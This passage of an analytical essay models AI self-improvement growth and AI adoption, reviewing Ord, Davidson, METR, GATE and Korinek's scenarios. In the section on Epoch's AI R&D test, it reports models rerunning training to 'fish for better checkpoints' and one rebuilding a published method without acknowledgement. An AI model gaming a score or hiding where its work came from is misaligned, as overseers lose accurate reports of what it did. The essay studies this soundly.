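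Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on whether a researcher plots capability or its logarithm, because when capability grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Singular growth is harder to create or remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, its logarithm does too. But some measures can reach infinity without capability becoming unlimited. An infinite time horizon, for example, would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

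### Solomonoff's halvings and a three-month floor

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example starts with computers whose speed doubles every two years. AI then takes over the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. This is the same path as r = 2 in the table above.

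Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, the generations last two years, six months, just under three months and so on, for a total of 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the way a laboratory trains its models takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that surrounds the model) in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out. AI might also learn to shorten training, but Ord expects this to reach a limit too.

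For language models, three months seems a reasonable guess at the shortest full generation with present methods. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. The table applies a three-month minimum to Solomonoff's example.

| Years elapsed | Capability with no floor | Capability with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
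| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The floor removes the singularity, but capability still eventually rises 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. The paths with and without the floor are identical until three months before the singularity would have occurred, so no one could detect the floor from earlier capability data.

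Ord's theorem is therefore less reassuring than it may sound, because it rules out infinity under realistic conditions but not a few years of growth that people living through it would find hard to tell apart from a singularity. Ord acknowledges this, and points out that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

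### How the growth ends

Ord describes a plausible path with two slowdowns. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops shrinking, growth settles into a much steeper exponential if each generation still multiplies capability by about the same factor, or into a straight line if each generation adds a fixed amount. Later, capability approaches a limit and levels off.

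That limit could be far below perfect intelligence. Researchers might run out of ways to improve silicon chips or neural networks, or lack the data to train certain skills. The process could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

The whole path is still an S-curve in the broad sense. Suppose capability in the three-month example can't go above a million times its starting level and follows a logistic curve towards that limit from the fourth year onwards. It reaches half the limit after about 7.7 years and 99% of it after about 9.4.

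No logistic curve fits the early part, though. Percentage growth on a logistic curve falls from the start, whatever the slope and ceiling, but in the example it rises for nearly four years. A logistic curve through the first two years' figures would put capability at no more than 5.7 in year five, but in the example it is 512.

This failure would be almost invisible on an ordinary graph of the completed path. Capability after four years is only 0.003% of its limit, so those years look like a flat line, and a logistic curve fitted to the later years would seem to fit the whole path. But at the start, that curve gives a capability of about 0.0005 instead of 1, which is 2,000 times too low. A logarithmic scale would make the error obvious.

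### Whether AI is improving itself yet

AI companies use AI to build AI. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI system had yet designed its own successor without human help.

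*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of one of the harder parts, inventing a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics processor, without internet access, to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing it.

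Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

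Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that coming up with the idea isn't the only obstacle.

It was only one test, and a demanding one, since most human research projects don't produce a method worth publishing either. AI can also speed up research by doing the engineering faster, without inventing anything. But the step from L to CA requires AI to do the whole job, which these models couldn't do.

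METR looked instead at whether a laboratory was moving faster. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

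The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

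In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running forum thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited later from large-scale reasoning training, which would be a single gain from a new method rather than a loop that keeps accelerating.

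Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links. Better AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research, and more research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link, because AI's contribution to research grew faster than expected, but weaker evidence for the second. Progress sped up although growth in computing power didn't, so extra labour must help somewhat, but a shortage of computing for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson sees some evidence for the third link, in that a given amount of research now yields more progress than before. Overall, Davidson thinks sustained acceleration "could still go either way".

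Computing power also matters if some methods work well only in large models. In a made-up example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power would miss most of that gain, so past progress would make the loop look stronger than it is. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how often companies probably measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data needed to check.

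### The break in OpenAI's training data

The most dramatic numbers come from OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which had been kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an even better model that OpenAI has not released.

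Part of the contrast comes from how little pretraining improved earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated human research to a large stock of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

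Explaining a break like that doesn't seem to require I.J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. If gw is right, the rapid improvement should fade as the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is driving it, each new model should help keep it going. The steep line covers less than a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the data may not account for the difference. OpenAI admits that the code sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write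 code.

Broader measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch between loss and two capability measures, one of which is Epoch's index of many benchmarks. METR suggests that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a better base model doesn't necessarily raise benchmark scores by a matching amount.

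Even a real sevenfold change wouldn't show that growth is singular, because two straight lines describe only one change of pace, while r above 1 implies repeated acceleration. Loss can't fall below zero, so it can't itself go to infinity as A does in the equations. To apply Ord's theorem, researchers would need to know how long each model takes to help produce the next, and whether that time is still falling. gw estimates that about five or six months separated OpenAI's March model from GPT-6.2, but one interval isn't enough to show a trend.

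All of these equations describe capability. Their terms are the AI's performance, the computing power and labour that go into research, and the time between generations. They have no terms for the number of users, the price or the share of people's work, so they would give the same results whether people took up AI quickly, slowly or not at all.

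## What a model of improvement and adoption together must contain

Most adoption models have the opposite gap. They describe the users in detail, but leave the technology's improvement out or take it as given. The failures on both sides suggest five things that a combined model would need:

- A capability path that need not be steady. A logistic curve fitted to calendar time goes wrong when improvement speeds up or stops.
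- A ceiling that depends on capability, because a better technology is worth using for more things.
- Depth of use as well as breadth. By the American survey figures for spring 2026, the average person who used generative AI for work spent only about 16% of the working week with it and could do much more.
- A reorganisation rate, the yearly rate at which users close the gap between their present use and the use that would pay, that can change as the technology improves.
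- A return flow from use to improvement, through revenue, data and experience.

Assumptions about how capability improves can by themselves greatly change a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one parameter sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter could move the date when AI takes over all of a laboratory's programming from 2028 to 2049.

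### A model with one equation

A very small model is enough to show what the reorganisation rate does. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates.

Let u be the share of all work that people do with AI. This combines breadth and depth, so if half of workers use AI for a fifth of their work, u is 10%. Let S be the share of work for which AI would pay at its present capability. (In the substitution model S was a market share.) Then

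du/dt = h(S − u),

where h is the reorganisation rate. If AI would pay for 50% of work, people use it for 10% and h is 0.2 a year, use rises by 8 percentage points a year.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) offers a way to connect the ceiling S to capability. For each task, it multiplies the value of success by the chance of success, then subtracts the expected cost of failure, the time the task takes (including checking) and the cost of interrupting other work. S is the share of tasks for which the result is positive. Suppose AI saves $100 when it gets a task right, and checking costs $10. If a mistake costs $50, AI is worth using once it succeeds more than 40% of the time, but that threshold rises to 82% if a mistake costs $400. The paper relies heavily on synthetic data, so its equations are more useful than its results.

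To isolate the effect of h, suppose AI suddenly becomes good enough for all work. S is then 1 from the start, and u begins at zero.

| Years elapsed | Use with h fixed at 0.2 | Use with h starting at 0.2 and doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 45% | 87% |
| 4 | 55% | 99% |
| 5 | 63% | nearly 100% |

If h is fixed, use grows fastest on the first day and slows from then on, as in the Bass equation without imitation, so the curve is not an S. Use takes 11 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If h doubles every year, the same rise takes 2.7 years, and the curve is an S again because use speeds up until it reaches about half of all work and then slows.

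Capability is identical in the two columns, so the difference comes from h. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that h stays low however good AI gets, while people who expect AI to remove obstacles to its own use expect h to rise with capability. Even a small rise in h would make adoption fast. METR's latest estimate is that AI's time horizon grows tenfold a year, so h would double every year if each tenfold increase in the horizon doubled it. If doubling h took a hundredfold increase, adoption would still go from 10% to 90% in only 4.2 years.

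Better AI could raise h by doing some of the reorganising. It could also give people more reason to reorganise soon, since people in Alpay and Alpay's model switch sooner when they have more to gain. But h could fall if each new version made the last reorganisation obsolete and managers kept putting off the next one. If h started at 0.2 and halved every year, use would level off at about 25%, even if AI were profitable in every use.

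### When capability arrives gradually

AI will not become good enough for all work overnight, so suppose the share of work for which it does not yet pay shrinks at a rate c. With c at 1 a year and h fixed at 0.2, use follows an S-curve and takes 11.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. Doubling the speed of improvement, to c = 2, shortens that time by less than four months, because users were already far behind what AI could do. In this case, the weak form of the claim, that improvement sets the slope, is nearly false.

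Swapping the two rates, so that c is 0.2 and h is 1, gives exactly the same path of use, although slow improvement now holds use back instead of slow organisations. The two rates enter the solution symmetrically, so no amount of data on use could show which one was slow.

In both cases, people use AI for 54% of work after five years. If AI then stopped improving, use would keep rising to 99% in the case where organisations had been slow to adopt it, but level off at 63% in the case where the technology had been slow to improve. So Patel and his opponents could agree on every adoption figure published so far and still expect very different futures.

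### What use gives back to improvement

Use also improves capability, which the model so far leaves out. Customers pay for the computing power that trains the next AI model, their work produces data, and developers learn from them what goes wrong. To include this effect, a modeller would make S rise faster when u is higher.

The return flow matters most when limited capability is holding back use. If AI is already worth its cost for most work and h is low, a better model adds little to use. The return flow also matters only to the extent that developers need outside users. Investors can supply money before customers do, and a laboratory can test programming tools on its own staff, but it can't learn much about nursing without hospitals.

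Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. It models the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. With Davidson's best guesses, this takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress and about five if AI also speeds up research and the wider economy. Not all of that speed-up depends on ordinary customers, because AI companies and chipmakers would do much of the research, and Davidson expects them to adopt AI quickly.

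Wider use can also slow improvement. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), training and running AI draw on the same stock of computing power. If a laboratory is short of chips, taking on more customers leaves less computing power for training. The extra revenue helps only after manufacturers have made more chips and the laboratory has bought them.

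### How published models treat the delay

In *GATE*, capability depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Between a lower and an upper threshold, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower one and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then each year AI becomes able to do another quarter of the tasks it couldn't do at the lower threshold, and after four years it can do them all.

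That path is a ramp with sharp corners, and no gradual adjustment in the workplace smooths it. A hypothetical planner uses AI for a task as soon as the benefits exceed the costs, so h is effectively infinite. Workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to other tasks either immediately or never. The delays come from investment, because building data centres and other capital quickly costs more than building them slowly.

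Davidson's model has no delay between developing AI and using it. Its definition of AI that can "readily" perform a task requires only that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made this a priority. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 0.7 years by the time full automation is a year away. Davidson says such growth rates are too high because the model leaves out the delay.

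Davidson also separates the speed at which capability rises from the speed at which it affects the world. The effects would usually come more slowly, but better AI might shorten the delay. AI far above human ability might remove it, and the effects could then arrive faster than the capabilities did. This argument for a rising h appears in Davidson's discussion but not in the equations.

The AI Futures Project's model covers AI's contribution to software research inside one leading AI company, but leaves out chip research, chip production and automation in the rest of the economy. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, thinks these could matter even within a year. Partly for that reason, he puts the chance of getting from fully automated programming to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model.

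Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating capability from use in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for Anthropic. They use one logistic curve for the share of work AI can affect and another for the share of that work people do with it. They call the second share diffusion and put it at 10% in mid-2026. This is lower than the share of firms using AI, because those firms use it for only a few tasks. Diffusion reaches 20%, 40% or 60% by 2030, depending on the scenario.

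One can use these figures to calculate how long diffusion takes and what h would have to be. In the one-equation model, S is the share of work AI can affect, and u is S multiplied by diffusion.

| Scenario | Share of all work done with AI in 2030 | Time for diffusion to go from 10% to 90% | Implied h in mid-2026 | Implied h in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 19 years | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.6 years | 0.08 | 0.32 |
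| Extreme | 30% | 5.9 years | 0.14 | 0.67 |

The reorganisation rate, which is not a quantity in the paper, rises in every scenario. A logistic diffusion curve has a built-in rise that comes from use, as in a contagion model, rather than from better AI.

The two curves also do not affect each other. A user of the model can combine the extreme scenario's capability with the modest scenario's diffusion, and people would then do 10% of work with AI in 2030 instead of 30%. By the paper's first-order approximation, AI would raise productivity by about 5% instead of 14%. The published scenarios always pair faster capability with faster diffusion, but that link comes from the choice of scenarios, not from the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says the extreme scenario would probably need both AI that improves itself and rapid adoption,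 which may well be right.

| Model | What sets AI's capability | Delay before people use it | Return flow from use to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Effective compute | None at work, but investment takes time | Higher output pays for more AI |
| Davidson | Effective compute | None | AI speeds up research and raises investment |
| AI Futures Project | Computing power and research, with time horizons as the guide | Not modelled outside the laboratory | Only from research in the laboratory |
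| Korinek and colleagues | A logistic curve chosen in advance | A second logistic curve chosen in advance | None |

None of the four models has an equation in which better AI shortens the delay before people use it. Users can explore many assumptions about capability, but they can't use the models to settle whether adoption keeps up with capability.

### Booms and busts

A return flow through investment can make use fall as well as rise, which no S-curve allows. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, start with a group of related technologies. Each follows a logistic curve, but its ceiling can move:

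dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

dK/dt = σ max(0, Y − y).

Here y is the level of one technology, r its growth rate and K its ceiling. Y is the combined level of related technologies, and σ measures how strongly they raise the ceiling. A technology can level off and then grow again when related technologies, such as chips, improve and raise its ceiling. The modeller therefore does not have to add each new wave by hand, as with stacked S-curves. But y can stand for performance, production or demand, so the equations do not separate improvement from adoption.

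A second set of equations links supply, demand and investment in one product. Sales attract investment, investment adds to supply, and supply uses up demand, which later recovers. If the ceiling on demand is 2 and every other constant is 1, all three settle at steady levels. If each unit of investment adds three times as much supply, they keep rising and falling. Raising the ceiling from 2 to 6 instead has the same effect, so a sudden jump in what a technology can be used for could start a cycle.

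When Roman and Bertolotti combine the two sets of equations, strong investment or strong links between technologies can produce chaotic booms and busts. They reproduce the boom and bust in sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, and warn of another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse.

NFTs are a poor guide to a technology that firms use for work, and the model doesn't predict when an AI winter might come. The mechanism is still plausible, though, and Amodei is cautious about spending on computing power because of this risk. A bust would probably reduce investment more than use, because people who already find AI worthwhile would have little reason to stop using it.

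### Limits that software cannot remove

If h is 0.2, the average wait before people adopt AI where it would pay is five years. Some of that time goes on steps that AI could speed up, such as programming and drafting documents. The rest might go on building work, official approval or watching what happens to patients. The table assumes that S is 1 from the start and that each year AI halves the time taken by the steps it can speed up.

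| Part of the five-year wait that AI cannot shorten | Time for use to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 4 years | 9.0 years |
| All 5 years | 11.0 years |

Of the steps that AI can't shorten, the slowest matters most, but only if it is necessary. For example, if a data centre can generate its own electricity, a long queue for a grid connection need not delay it.

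A medical trial that has to follow patients for two years takes at least two years, however quickly AI analyses the results. The faster AI improves, the further this delay leaves hospitals behind the latest systems. If AI's time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, a hospital that can use only systems with two years of trial data will always have one with about a hundredth of the latest system's time horizon.

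Law can delay the use of AI or exclude it from some work. A licensing rule that takes two years to satisfy lengthens the wait. A rule that only a human judge may pass sentence removes sentencing from S, and no increase in h brings it back. *GATE* leaves out both kinds of rule, although it mentions lawyers and judges as occupations where regulation might restrict automation.

Chips and power limit how fast the total amount of AI work can grow. Davidson guessed that world spending on computing would double about every three years once demand took off, or grow about 26% a year. He based this partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, the amount of AI work this spending supports would grow about 3.8-fold a year. Better software can therefore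 get much more work out of a limited supply of chips, but it can't do the same for building sites or trials.

In *GATE*, a formula makes investment more expensive the faster it happens. If a firm or country with capital worth K adds an amount I in a year, the cost is

I + aI²/(2K),

where a is roughly the number of years over which capital could double without serious extra cost. If a is 2 and existing capital is worth 100, adding 10 costs 11, adding 50 costs 75 and adding 100 costs 200. This captures the general difficulty of building quickly, but not a particular shortage. Erdil and colleagues name electricity and advanced chip manufacturing as limits that might bind harder than the formula implies. They also cite research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations.

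Work that AI can't do also limits how much AI can raise output. In Davidson's model, automating half of all tasks raises output at least twofold but at most eightfold, even with unlimited AI workers, because people still have to do the other half. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if AI did all cognitive work and nobody built any more machines or buildings, output would rise about sixfold.

Research has the same problem when it needs laboratories and experiments. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. They say their estimates of this effect are probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate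 how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Telling a fixed reorganisation rate from a rising one

Nobody can calculate h from figures on use alone. The share of American work hours spent using generative AI has averaged about 5% and has been rising by roughly 1.3 percentage points a year. Those figures imply an h of about 0.27 if S, the share of work hours in which AI would be worth using, is 10%, but only about 0.03 if S is 50%. A sudden acceleration in use would not show that h had risen either, because a better model might have raised S without changing h.

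Some other observations would help:

- Use of AI for a task it could already do well several years ago. S hardly changes for such a task, so the number of people who would gain from AI but don't use it shows h directly. With h fixed at 0.2, that number shrinks by 18% every year. If h starts at 0.2 and doubles yearly, the number shrinks by 25% in the first year, 44% in the second and 68% in the third.
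- The time from the release of a new capability until half the people who would gain from it use it. With h fixed at 0.2, this is always about three and a half years. With h doubling every year, it is 1.8 years for a capability released now and four and a half months for one released three years later.
- Installation records, which should show the legal and training steps getting shorter, and not only the programming, if h is rising for lasting reasons.
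- The gap between start-ups and established firms that do similar work with the same models. A start-up has little to reorganise. If better AI makes reorganising easier, established firms should catch up faster with each new generation of models.

The release-to-use times are the most informative, because they can also distinguish the effect of better AI from that of imitation. If people copy their colleagues, h rises as more of them use AI for a task, even if the AI stays the same. But each new capability would then have to spread from a few early users again, and would take about as long as the one before. If h rises because AI has improved, later capabilities should spread faster from the start. Experience with earlier versions could also make later capabilities spread faster, so researchers would need to compare experienced users with people who have never used AI.
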